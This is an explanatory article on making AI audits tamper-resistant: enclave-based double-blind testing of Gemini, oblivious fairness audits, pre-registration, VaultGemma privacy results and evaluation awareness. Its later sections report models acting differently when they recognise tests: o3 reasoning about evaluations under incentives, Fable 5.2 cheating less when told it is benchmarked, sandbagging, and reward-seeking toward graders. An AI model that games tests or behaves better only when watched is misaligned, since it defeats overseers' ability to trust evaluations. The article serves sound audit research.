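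Meta then released a different model from the one it had entered on LMArena's leaderboard. The entry was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Meta called it a chat-optimised version, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models. When LMArena added the released version, it came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

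Hiding the questions would not have prevented either practice, because a developer can pick the best of 27 scores, or release a different model afterwards, without seeing them. To stop developers from picking their best score, Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and limit private versions to, for example, three at a time.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also describes a different problem, which hidden questions would help with. The Arena sends its users' prompts to the developers' servers, and developers can train on them. In the paper's experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. The pilot was meant to stop this kind of leak.

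### Two private tests of one Gemini model

Google DeepMind announced the pilot on 27 August 2026 in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The pilot evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, which was then about a year old.

The first evaluator was AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched it in January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI took its prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore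 AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

AVERI's test ran on one Google Cloud machine. It had an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and an 80-gigabyte NVIDIA H100 GPU with its own protected mode. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

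1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares her prompts and grading code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that side only one extra power, which is to switch it off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, they can exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to develop against.
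5. Each side uploads its secret files and its code, with some lines of the code blacked out if necessary.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever the two sides have agreed on.

Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers to its prompts, according to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*. AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The public learned how the test worked but not how Gemini performed, because nobody published a safety score.

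OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial, in 2024, in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used the old public model GPT-2 and part of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a secret to protect.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing work at under 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA blog post. They report no measurement from the pilot. In their experience, legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles.

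### How the enclave shows what it is running

Before the auditor uploads her prompts, she needs to know what the software in the enclave will do with them. When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before running it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The processor signs the hashes with a key that its manufacturer has certified.

The signed report also contains a public key and a random number. The enclave creates a new key each time it starts, and this key ties the auditor's encrypted channel to that enclave. The random number is one the auditor sent, which shows that the report is new.

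The hashes help the auditor only if she knows which programs they belong to. She may have read the operating system's source code, but the machine runs a compiled file. Compiling the same source twice often gives different files, for instance because the compiler records the time. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the public source gets exactly the same file, and so the same hash. The auditor can compile it herself or rely on someone she trusts, and a single person who publishes a mismatch can expose a substituted program. The processor's internal code is closed, so she has to trust the manufacturer for that, as she already does for the signature.

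The developer won't want to show the auditor all the code that runs its model, but any lines it hides might send her prompts to an outside server. PySyft addresses this with a list of approved operations. Code for running a model is mostly elementary steps, such as adding two tables of numbers, from public libraries like PyTorch. The trade secret is how the developer combines them. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden lines use only operations on the list, none of which can reach a network. The auditor can hide parts of her grading code in the same way.

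The grading code could still leak weights from the enclave through the result it returns. Code that averages 1,000 scores and code that copies out 1,000 weights can both consist of harmless-looking arithmetic. The developer therefore also has to check what the code returns, and limiting the size of the result would help.

### What AVERI took on trust

The pilot didn't fully meet this design. Rebuilding Gemini from open-library operations would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's proprietary code remained. AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of this code or restrict it to the approved list. Google publishes the expected hashes for the enclave's open-source operating system, but each build needs a private signing key, so outsiders can't reproduce the builds. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

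These gaps matter more here than for an ordinary cloud customer. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them. Usually the cloud company has no stake in what its customers compute, but in the pilot it belonged to the same group as the developer. Google supplied the model, the machine, some unreadable code and the service that verified the machine. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but AVERI has to trust Google for part of this claim.

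This still improves on the usual arrangement, in which prompts arrive in plain text and an ordinary logging system can store them by accident. A stronger version would use another company's cloud and an independent verification service, but Google would then have to trust a competitor's data centre with its encrypted weights.

### What the pilot binds for the next audit

If the prompts stayed secret, AVERI can use them again on the next Gemini model and compare the results. Google's confidential report may have revealed a little about the prompts. The technical report mentions no public commitment to the prompts or the grading rules, so outsiders couldn't tell if AVERI changed either before the next test.

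The pilot doesn't commit Google to a particular set of weights. Trask and colleagues report no hash of the weights and no comparison with the model that Google's customers use. The software measurements they describe don't cover the weights, which Google streamed into the enclave separately. Only the name "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite" connects the tested model with the public service, and one name can cover two different models, as "Llama 4 Maverick" did. Nothing suggests that Google swapped the model, but readers couldn't detect a swap from the published record.

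Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could one day stop a model that altered its own weights, because the hash would no longer match. But the measurements they describe happen as the software loads, so catching a later change would require a program that kept hashing the weights during the test.

To connect the test with later versions, the enclave could sign a record before it shuts down. The record would need:

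- a commitment to the weights, computed inside the enclave by code that both sides had approved
- hashes of the system prompt, filters and decoding settings used in the test
- the hashes of the enclave's software
- a commitment to the prompts and the grading rules
- the date and the model's public name.

This would take little computing. Hashing a file large enough to fill the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory takes 80 seconds at one gigabyte a second. Google would then have to use one of the serving-time checks described earlier to show that its public answers come from the same weights. If Google serves the model in a different number format, the hashes won't match, so the record would have to cover the conversion too.

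With Llama 4 Maverick, the last step would have been easy because Meta published the weights of the released version. If the leaderboard had recorded a hash of the version it tested, anyone could have downloaded the released weights, hashed them and seen that the two hashes differed.

### Hiding which answers count

The auditor can also do without an enclave and let the developer see all the questions, as long as the developer doesn't know which ones count. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can happen when a company does know. According to a 2025 Reuters investigation, Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. It then ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found, which was cheaper than checking all its advertisers.

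A fairness audit is just as easy to cheat if the developer can recognise the audit. To reduce a gap d to a limit ε, the developer must change at least (d − ε) × n answers, where n is the size of the smaller group in the test. With 200 men and 200 women, the developer can hide one percentage point of the gap by changing two answers.

The proposed protocol has four steps.

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large set of candidate cases.
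2. The developer runs its model on all of them and commits to the table of answers.
3. The auditor picks some of the cases at random and fetches their answers by "private information retrieval", which hides her choice from the developer.
4. She calculates the gap and passes or fails the model.

In outline, the auditor makes a list with a one at the position of the answer she wants and a zero everywhere else, then encrypts every number. The developer can calculate with the encrypted numbers but can't read them. It multiplies each answer in its table by the number at the same position, adds up the products and returns the encrypted total. Every other answer has been multiplied by zero, so when the auditor decrypts the total, she gets the answer she wanted. The commitment lets her check that the developer used the original table. A lookup in a table of 128 kibibytes, which has room for about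 a million yes-or-no answers, took around a millisecond.

The developer can still falsify the table before it commits. To catch this, the auditor includes "canaries", cases whose answers she already knows, perhaps because she sent them to the public service as a customer. If the developer has altered m of N answers, k canaries reveal the tampering with probability 1 − (1 − q × m/N)^k, where q is the chance that the developer can't recognise a canary.

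Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to seven combinations of dataset and protected group, assuming the developer wants to hide half of its gap. The table shows the results for three of these combinations with 50 canaries.

| Data and groups compared | True gap | Answers altered, ordinary audit | Answers altered, hidden selection | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 2.8 points | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% → 36% |
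| Reoffending (COMPAS), by race | 16.4 points | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% → 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 0.8 points | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% → 2.8% |

The number of altered answers quadruples, but detection depends on their share, which only doubles. Even that doubling depends heavily on how the simulation is set up. A developer that doesn't know which cases count has to leave a safety margin below the limit in case the draw is unlucky. The paper uses a cautious formula for this margin, and in all seven combinations the margin is larger than the limit itself. The simulated developer therefore removes its whole gap instead of half of it, which takes twice the share of changes. A real developer might be able to pass with fewer changes.

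Suppose a lender has a true refusal gap of three points, a limit of two and a refusal rate of about 20%. To pass an ordinary audit of 2,500 men and 2,500 women, it has to change 25 answers, or 0.5%. If the auditor instead secretly draws the same number of cases from 50,000 applications, the lender would remove the whole gap under the cautious formula, changing 750 answers, or 1.5%. Under the usual normal approximation, about 475 changes are enough to pass four times out of five. With 50 canaries and q at 0.8, as in the paper, the chance of detection is 18% in the ordinary audit and about 32% in the hidden one, compared with 45% in the hidden audit under the cautious formula.

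Canaries from the public service also allow the audited answers to be compared with the ones customers get, which the Gemini pilot never did. Canaries labelled by crowd workers are weaker evidence because their labels are the correct answers, so a mismatch may be an ordinary model error.

The method needs no special hardware and no review of the developer's code. But the developer sees all the candidate questions and can train its next model on them, so the method wouldn't suit AVERI's unused prompts about weapons. The developer also has to answer many questions whose answers nobody will look at, which takes little compute for the tree-based classifiers in these experiments but more for a large language model.

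### A later model with the same answers

Suppose the developer answers every question honestly but, after the auditor leaves, switches to a model that gives the same answers to her questions and different answers to others. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, call an audit manipulation-proof if no such switch can change the measured gap by more than a small amount. They look for the two models whose gaps differ most among those that match all the recorded answers. Each gap can range from −100 to +100 points, so the two can differ by at most 200.

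If the developer's type of model can produce any pattern of answers, the largest difference is 100 × (2 − a − b) points, where a and b are the shares of each group's possible cases that the auditor has asked about. Asking about 10% of each group leaves a difference of 180 points. Only the number of questions from each group matters, so choosing them carefully works no better than drawing them at random. The 2024 paper proves a similar result for models that can fit any test set of up to a certain size and still be accurate on other cases.

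Its experiments covered four types of model on three small datasets, and more flexible models left more room for manipulation. On two of the datasets, the most flexible models allowed close to the maximum possible manipulation. The experiments did not include language models, which are far more flexible than any of the models tested.

The lender's 5,000 test applications are a tiny fraction of all the applications people could write. If the lender's model gives the same 5,000 answers in July as it did in March, the auditor still can't rule out that it now refuses most other women. To do that, she would need new test applications or proof that the weights haven't changed.

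## Writing down the test and the pass mark before the results

A lender that never sees the auditor's test applications can't tune its model to them, but the auditor can still change the test after seeing the results. Suppose the lender refuses only the woman in 115 of the auditor's 2,500 matched pairs and only the man in 50. The gap is 65/2,500, or 2.6 percentage points, so the lender fails. If the auditor then drops 16 of the 115 pairs as unrealistic, the gap falls to 49/2,484, or 1.97 points, and the lender passes. She could also switch to the four-fifths benchmark that American bias auditors use, which requires women's approval rate to be at least 80% of men's. If the lender approves 77.4% of women and 80% of men, the ratio is 97%, and it passes.

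Pre-registration means recording the test, the measure and the pass mark before anyone sees a result. It binds auditors, as well as developers that publish their own test results and might otherwise report only the favourable ones. Medicine has had a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, since 2000. Psychologists took up the practice after a 2015 project repeated a large set of published studies. Of the originals, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did.

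Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that the temptation is greater with AI because another run takes seconds and costs cents. She simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned earlier. She varied the model, the prompt, the questions and the handling of outliers to produce 2,430 versions of the study. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse.

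### What a registration has to fix

Vaccaro proposes a template for registrations, as do Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which covers audits of AI research agents, adds rules for selecting results and for stopping. The table applies their main items to the lender's audit.

| Item | What to record | The lender's audit |
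|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, with a hash if the weights are available | The hash of the March weights, and the cutoff of 620 |
| Inputs | The full text of every prompt, or a hash of the dataset | A hash of the 5,000 applications |
| Measure | A formula that uses only valid answers | Pairs where only the woman is refused, minus pairs where only the man is, divided by all pairs |
| Pass mark | The threshold and how to apply it | A measured gap of at most two points |
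| Sample size | The number of cases | 2,500 pairs |
| Exclusions | What makes an answer invalid, and what happens to it | Rerun once, then count as a refusal |
| Stopping rule | When testing ends | After all 2,500 pairs, with no early look at the gap |

Language models sometimes decline to answer or answer in the wrong format. The auditor should write down in advance whether she will drop, retry or count those cases, because choosing afterwards may let her determine the result. If a second language model grades the answers, she should also record its version and instructions.

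The stopping rule matters because repeated looks give a bad model more chances to pass. Suppose a test wrongly passes a bad model 5% of the time. If the auditor looks at the result after each fifth of the cases and stops at the first pass, the chance of a wrong pass rises above 10%. Abandoned audits cause the same problem. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* therefore gives each audit a share of a fixed error budget and counts that share as used as soon as the audit starts. If the auditor accepts a 5% chance of any wrong pass in a year and plans five audits, each gets 1%, and an audit she abandons halfway still uses up its 1%.

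Vaccaro also wants researchers to disclose what they tried before registering. A researcher who tested fifteen prompts before choosing one may have done nothing wrong, but may also have picked the prompt that gave the expected answer.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the kinds of harm a safety test covers and the lowest rate at which it should be able to detect them. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers, an auditor needs about 3,000 prompts. If she registers 300, readers will know in advance that a clean result is only weak evidence against failures that rare.

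### Showing that the plan came first

The auditor hashes the registration and sends the hash to an independent timestamping service. The service adds the time and signs both, following the RFC 3161 standard. Anyone can later check that the registration she presents existed at that time. If she amends it, the new version includes the hash of the old one, so readers can see what changed.

A timestamp on a registered test doesn't prove that nobody had already run it. In a clinical trial, the patients' results don't exist yet when the researchers register. But anyone with access to a released model can run many versions of a test before registering the one with the most convenient result.

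Thomas and colleagues suggest registering the test before the model it will use is released. They tried this with two questions whose true answers they knew. In one, a model judged which peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the answer should have been none. In the other, it judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and it should have picked the second day about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a false result whenever a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. When a combination gave a false result on one model, it did not give one on the next model released in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries.

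Luck in the earlier results probably explains part of this. The diary test used 100 pairs of days, and a model that guessed at random would score at least 53% in about 31% of runs. Thomas and colleagues also pre-registered their own experiment in March 2026. Of the seven combinations that had given false results on the previous model, six failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards.

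The lender's auditor can similarly register her test before she has any access to the model, while the lender commits to the model before seeing the test.

### Two results for one private model

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it had trained with differential privacy. This technique adds noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the model. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

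P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2 and δ is about one in nine billion. Apart from δ, one record can make any outcome at most about 7.4 (e^2) times as likely. A record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), treats repeated copies as separate records. For a sequence that occurs five times, the general theory multiplies ε by five. This raises the factor to about 22,000 (e^10), so the guarantee provides almost no limit.

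Google also tested whether the model had memorised its training text. The team took about a million random samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact matches and no continuations that differed by up to 10%.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text, and whose first 50 tokens have only one continuation there. VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 7.6% of passages on a single attempt and 9.8% when given five attempts. Gemma 2 2B, a larger model that Google trained with a similar recipe but without differential privacy, scored 10.9% on a single attempt, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 10.7%.

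Both results can be true, and neither contradicts the formal guarantee. No matches in a million random samples means the overall rate is probably below three in a million, but passages that recur often may be a tiny part of the sample. Diwan and colleagues also couldn't check how often each passage appeared in VaultGemma's training data, because they had no access to it.

In *Two numbers from VaultGemma* (2026), James Dreben argues that the two sides can't settle which result matters because nobody said beforehand which test would count. He proposes the following arrangement.

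1. When it releases a model, the publisher signs a disclosure. This contains the formal privacy claim, the technical details needed to check it, and a list of tests that the publisher accepts as meaningful evidence.
2. For each test, the disclosure states what the attacker can do, how to choose the samples, how many queries to allow and what threshold to apply.
3. An outside auditor who runs one of these tests signs a receipt that includes the hash of the publisher's disclosure. She records any departures from the plan and the type of result.
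4. A program displays the two documents together.

Dreben's fuller proposal, *Pre-registered empirical privacy for DP model releases*, has four types of result. "Leakage-evidence" covers memorisation tests like the two on VaultGemma. "Formal-audit-lower-bound" covers tests that can establish a minimum value for ε. A minimum of 1.4 would be compatible with a claimed ε of 2, but a reliable minimum of 2.5 would contradict it. The other two types are "inconclusive" and "not-applicable". The program never displays "passed", because no test of this kind can prove that ε is below 2.

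In *VaultGemma receipt completion under the pre-registration proposal*, Dreben tries to fill in the publisher's disclosure for VaultGemma from public material and lists six missing details. One is a fixed identifier for the released weights. Without it, a later auditor can't show that she tested the same model Google did.

The proposal has two weak points. First, the publisher chooses the tests. Google might have listed only its own, and the Illinois team's result would still have been outside the agreed list. A customer or regulator would have to insist on a harder test. Second, the publisher signs at release, after it has had time to try every test in private. A timestamp from before the end of training would help. Dreben calls the proposal a draft and leaves open what would persuade a publisher to sign.

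### The PRML manifest

PRML, short for Pre-Registered ML Manifest, is an open file format for registrations. C. Öztürk develops it together with falsify, a program that creates and checks the files. Each file, or manifest, has nine required fields:

- the version of the format
- an identifier for the claim
- the time of creation
- the metric, such as accuracy
- the comparison, such as "at least"
- the threshold
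- the dataset's name and hash
- the random seed
- the person or organisation making the claim.

Öztürk's own walk-through, *Why ML accuracy numbers are unfalsifiable*, shows that the model's name and hash are optional, so a manifest can be valid without specifying which model it is about. No required field covers exclusions or a stopping rule either.

The program converts each manifest to one standard form before hashing it, because differences in spacing or field order would otherwise change the hash. The user can add a timestamp and an entry in a public log. After the test, the user enters the result, and the program returns PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED. In the documentation's example, the manifest requires an accuracy of at least 0.85, and a result of 0.934 passes. If someone then lowers the threshold to 0.80, the hash no longer matches and the program returns TAMPERED, even though 0.934 is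 above both thresholds.

The weak point is that someone types in the result. In a funding appeal on Manifund, Öztürk acknowledged that PRML couldn't yet tie a manifest to evidence from the run that produced the result, and said fixing this would cost $13,000. The program has since gained "linkage" commands, but according to the documentation for version 0.7.1, released on 15 November 2026, a receipt still doesn't show that the run happened after the timestamp or that the result is true.

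Auditors could close part of this gap themselves. If they use a public random number released after the timestamp to choose the test cases, nobody can have run exactly that test beforehand. An enclave could also include the manifest's hash in the record it signs, which would link the plan to the result.

Öztürk also set a public target for the project itself and later revised it. The appeal originally set a deadline of 1 December 2026 for another testing framework to adopt PRML. The deadline is now 1 February 2027, and a paying customer or an organisation that requires PRML receipts would also meet the target. The page records the change, so readers can see that the new target is easier and judge the reasons for themselves.

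PRML has hardly any other users so far. Öztürk wrote all four versions of the software alone and, in September, was still looking for someone to check its security in *independent cryptographic review of prml*. Other forms of pre-registration also seem rare in AI testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting on AI tests, has a field for whether the evaluators publicly registered their design before building the test. According to the Manifund appeal, that field was empty for all 635 benchmarks the framework covered. Öztürk also read 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish their thresholds, and could work out what counted as a good result in only three.

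### Two campaigns that failed their own thresholds

A pre-registered threshold can still be a bad one. Zhu and Zhang ran two pre-registered campaigns with language models as judges, and both failed a preliminary check on whether the judge answered consistently.

In the first campaign, one model wrote four step-by-step solutions to each of 80 arithmetic tasks. A second model, the judge, saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the steps and estimated the chance that the final answer was correct. The researchers repeated a tenth of these measurements and compared how the judge ranked the four solutions each time, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation had to be at least 0.90 but was 0.400, and 29 of 31 usable groups fell below the threshold.

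Yet the judge's individual estimates typically changed by only 0.007, against a registered limit of 0.03. The rankings were unstable because the estimates within a task were so close that a tiny fluctuation could change their order. In about 84% of tasks, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, and the smallest gap between two neighbouring estimates was typically 0.0000000003.

In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten solutions at once. Only 78 of 100 identical requests gave the same ranking a day later, when 99 were required, although all 100 requests matched the plan byte for byte and received valid answers.

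The same 100 repeats look much better under other measures.

| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The whole ranking is identical | 78 of 100 |
| The same solution comes first | 95 of 100 |
| Two solutions are in the same order | 4,436 of 4,500 pairs (98.6%) |

Zhu and Zhang could have called the judge nearly stable if they had chosen the measure afterwards, but they had registered it beforehand. The strictest measure isn't always the right one, though. If a later decision uses only the top solution, the registered threshold should apply to the top solution.

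The first campaign would have failed even with more data. Zhu and Zhang simulated a version with up to 748,000 requests, and it passed in none of 500 attempts. A trial run of about 1,000 requests would have shown beforehand that the campaign could not meet either threshold. They now recommend doing a trial run, then simulating the threshold with a sound judge and a faulty one, and adopting it only if the sound judge passes at least 90% of the time and the faulty one at most 10%. Combining several answers also helps. In another simulation, two separate sets of five combined rankings gave the same result 98% of the time.

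Zhu and Zhang disclose that they settled part of the second campaign's plan only after seeing two early results, although the 99% threshold was in place before the repeats began.

An auditor of reader-2 could make the same mistake. Suppose she registers a rule that the refusal gap may rise by at most 0.3 points between March and July. If the gap moves by 0.5 points when she runs the same applications twice in one afternoon, an unchanged model will often fail. She should first measure this variation on applications that she won't use in the audit, and describe that trial in the registration.

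### Secret cases and new faults

One objection to pre-registration is that a published test shows the developer what to train for. The auditor can avoid this by publishing only a hash of the test cases. The tool falsify supports this with a "sealed" option for whole manifests. She can still publish the measure, the pass mark and the sample size, since these help the developer much less than the cases would. After the audit, she can reveal the cases she used so that others can check her work. She can also keep a reserve set for next year. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies hold such reserves and control access to them.

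Outsiders can't judge the quality of the test cases until the auditor reveals them, but a second expert could read them under a confidentiality agreement before she seals them. The sealing also has to be sound, and Öztürk wants an outside reviewer to check whether a sealed PRML commitment could be opened as two different manifests.

Another objection is that a fixed test misses faults nobody thought of. If reader-2 gives low scores to women who mention parental leave, and none of the 5,000 applications mentions it, the registered test will never find the problem. Auditors therefore need time to look for faults outside the registered test, and Vaccaro's template allows this if they label the findings exploratory.

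Readers can use the label to decide how much weight to give a finding. Suppose the auditor tries 40 topics and finds that parental leave lowers women's scores. With so many topics, one or two may show a gap by chance. She should report what she found and how many topics she tried, then register a test of parental leave alone with fresh applications. If the possible harm is serious, the lender can send applications involving parental leave to a human reviewer without waiting for the second test.

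## Testing whether a frozen model acts differently when it recognises a test

Suppose that in July every commitment around reader-2 has held. The weights have the same hash as in March, the auditor registered her test before running it, and proofs tie the lender's scores to the audited model. Real women who apply for loans may still get worse scores than the invented women in her test, because the same weights can respond differently to inputs that look like tests.

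Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls in full only then. American regulators announced in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

A language model can pick up a similar pattern in training without anyone intending it. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness". In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could detect this distinction in the internal activity of all six models studied. Given one test prompt and one deployment prompt, it identified the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

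But a model can carry this information without using it. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. The auditor therefore has to measure the model's behaviour.

### Two versions that differ in one detail

A counterfactual probe is a pair of inputs that differ in one detail only. Let x₀ be a request, x₁ the same request with the detail added, and A the act that the auditor cares about. The effect of the detail is

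Δ = P(A | x₀) − P(A | x₁),

averaged over all the requests in the test. If Δ is zero, the detail makes no difference to how often the act occurs. If Δ is positive, the act is more common without the detail.

Researchers have long used this idea to look for discrimination. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent almost 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each résumé a name common among either white or Black Americans, and those with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to compare groups of different résumés. A model that keeps no memory between requests can score the same application twice. The lender's auditor already relies on this, since the applications in each of her 2,500 pairs differ only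 in the applicant's sex.

The auditor can look for evaluation awareness by keeping the applicant the same and changing a cue that the application is a test. Suppose she takes 400 applications from women who meet all the lender's written criteria, so every refusal is a mistake. She submits each one twice, once unchanged and once with the line "This application is part of a fairness audit".

| | Refused without the line | Approved without the line |
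|---|---|---|
| Refused with the line | 20 | 12 |
| Approved with the line | 36 | 332 |

The model refuses 56 of the 400 women (14%) without the line and 32 (8%) with it. Only the 48 pairs with different outcomes affect the gap. The model refuses 36 of these women only without the line and 12 only with it, so the gap is (36 − 12)/400, or 6 percentage points.

If the line had no effect, each of those 48 pairs would be equally likely to fall either way. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even by squaring the difference between the two counts and dividing by their sum. Here that gives (36 − 12)²/48 = 12. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a split as uneven as 36 to 12 less than once in 1,000 experiments. The margin formula from Akhtyamov's admission gate gives 3.3 points either way, so the true gap is probably between 2.7 and 9.3 points.

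She should then repeat the experiment with 400 matched men. If their refusals also fall by six points, the line reduces refusals equally for both sexes and the difference between them stays the same. If the model refuses 8% of the men with or without the line, a recognisable test will find no gap between the sexes, even though the model refuses real female applicants six points more often than men.

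### Fixing the cue in advance

The wording of a cue can determine the result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examined a model whose answers contain a particular marker more often when the prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's rate to nearly zero on every dataset. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can also be evaluated.

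An auditor who tried both lines but reported only one could make the same model look sensitive or insensitive to tests, so her registration should specify the pairs, the exact cue, the act and the threshold.

The threshold needs care, because failing to find a gap doesn't show that there is none. If the model acts differently within 48 of 400 pairs, half in each direction, the measured gap is zero but the margin of error is 3.4 points. To rule out a gap of more than two points at the same rate of differing pairs, the auditor would need about 1,150 pairs.

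Random variation in the model's answers makes small gaps harder to detect. Suppose the model refuses a certain application 30% of the time without the line and 20% of the time with it. If the auditor scores each version once, the outcomes will differ in 38% of attempts, and in more than a third of those the line will appear to have caused the refusal, even though it makes refusal less likely. This variation adds to both counts in McNemar's formula, so it can hide a real gap but doesn't create one.

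She can instead score each version ten times, subtract one version's refusal rate from the other's within each pair, and average the differences over the 400 pairs. The sample is still 400 applications, and treating the repeats as 4,000 separate pairs would make the result look more certain than it is. She should also alternate between the two versions so that a busy hour on the developer's servers affects both equally.

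### What cues do to recent models

Training can make a model mention tests more often even if no one trains it to. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) worked with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, to study OpenAI's reasoning model o3 during a part of its training that came before any safety training. In tests of whether the model would misbehave, the share of runs in which its written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no tests of this kind. In tests of pure ability, the share stayed at zero.

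In one experiment, researchers told the model either that scoring above a threshold would block its release, or that scoring below it would. The model's references to being evaluated became much more common during training, but only when a high score would block release, which gave the model a reason to do badly. A count of such remarks therefore reflects the incentive in the scenario as well as the model's ability to spot a test.

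*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), provides the most direct recent measurement of a cue's effect. It compares how models behave on a task that lets them cheat, with and without this line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%.

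The post calls these results very tentative. They come from a single task, and peralice chose the line because it had been the most revealing change in earlier work. Still, a 27-point drop is large enough to affect how people read other results. On the wider benchmark that includes such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and the next most honest model in about 30%. Part of that lead may depend on how much the tasks look like tests. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, the model exploited the flaw.

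Cues that a model is being tested don't always improve its behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests covered long tasks in which the model comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved performance in opposite directions.

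The lender's auditor should register separate probes for "This is a test" and "This is a fairness audit", because they are different cues. She should also check whether the model behaves better or worse in tests than outside them, since a lender whose model behaves worse in tests could be denied a certificate it deserves.

A model may deliberately do worse on capability tests than it could. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) that current methods may not reliably detect this.

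### Changing what the model has learned about the grader

A cue in the prompt can reveal to a model that it is being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models follow the preferences of their users and developers or those of the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. When the team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated the conflict as a trap and sided with the users. The team therefore introduced the difference in preferences through training instead.

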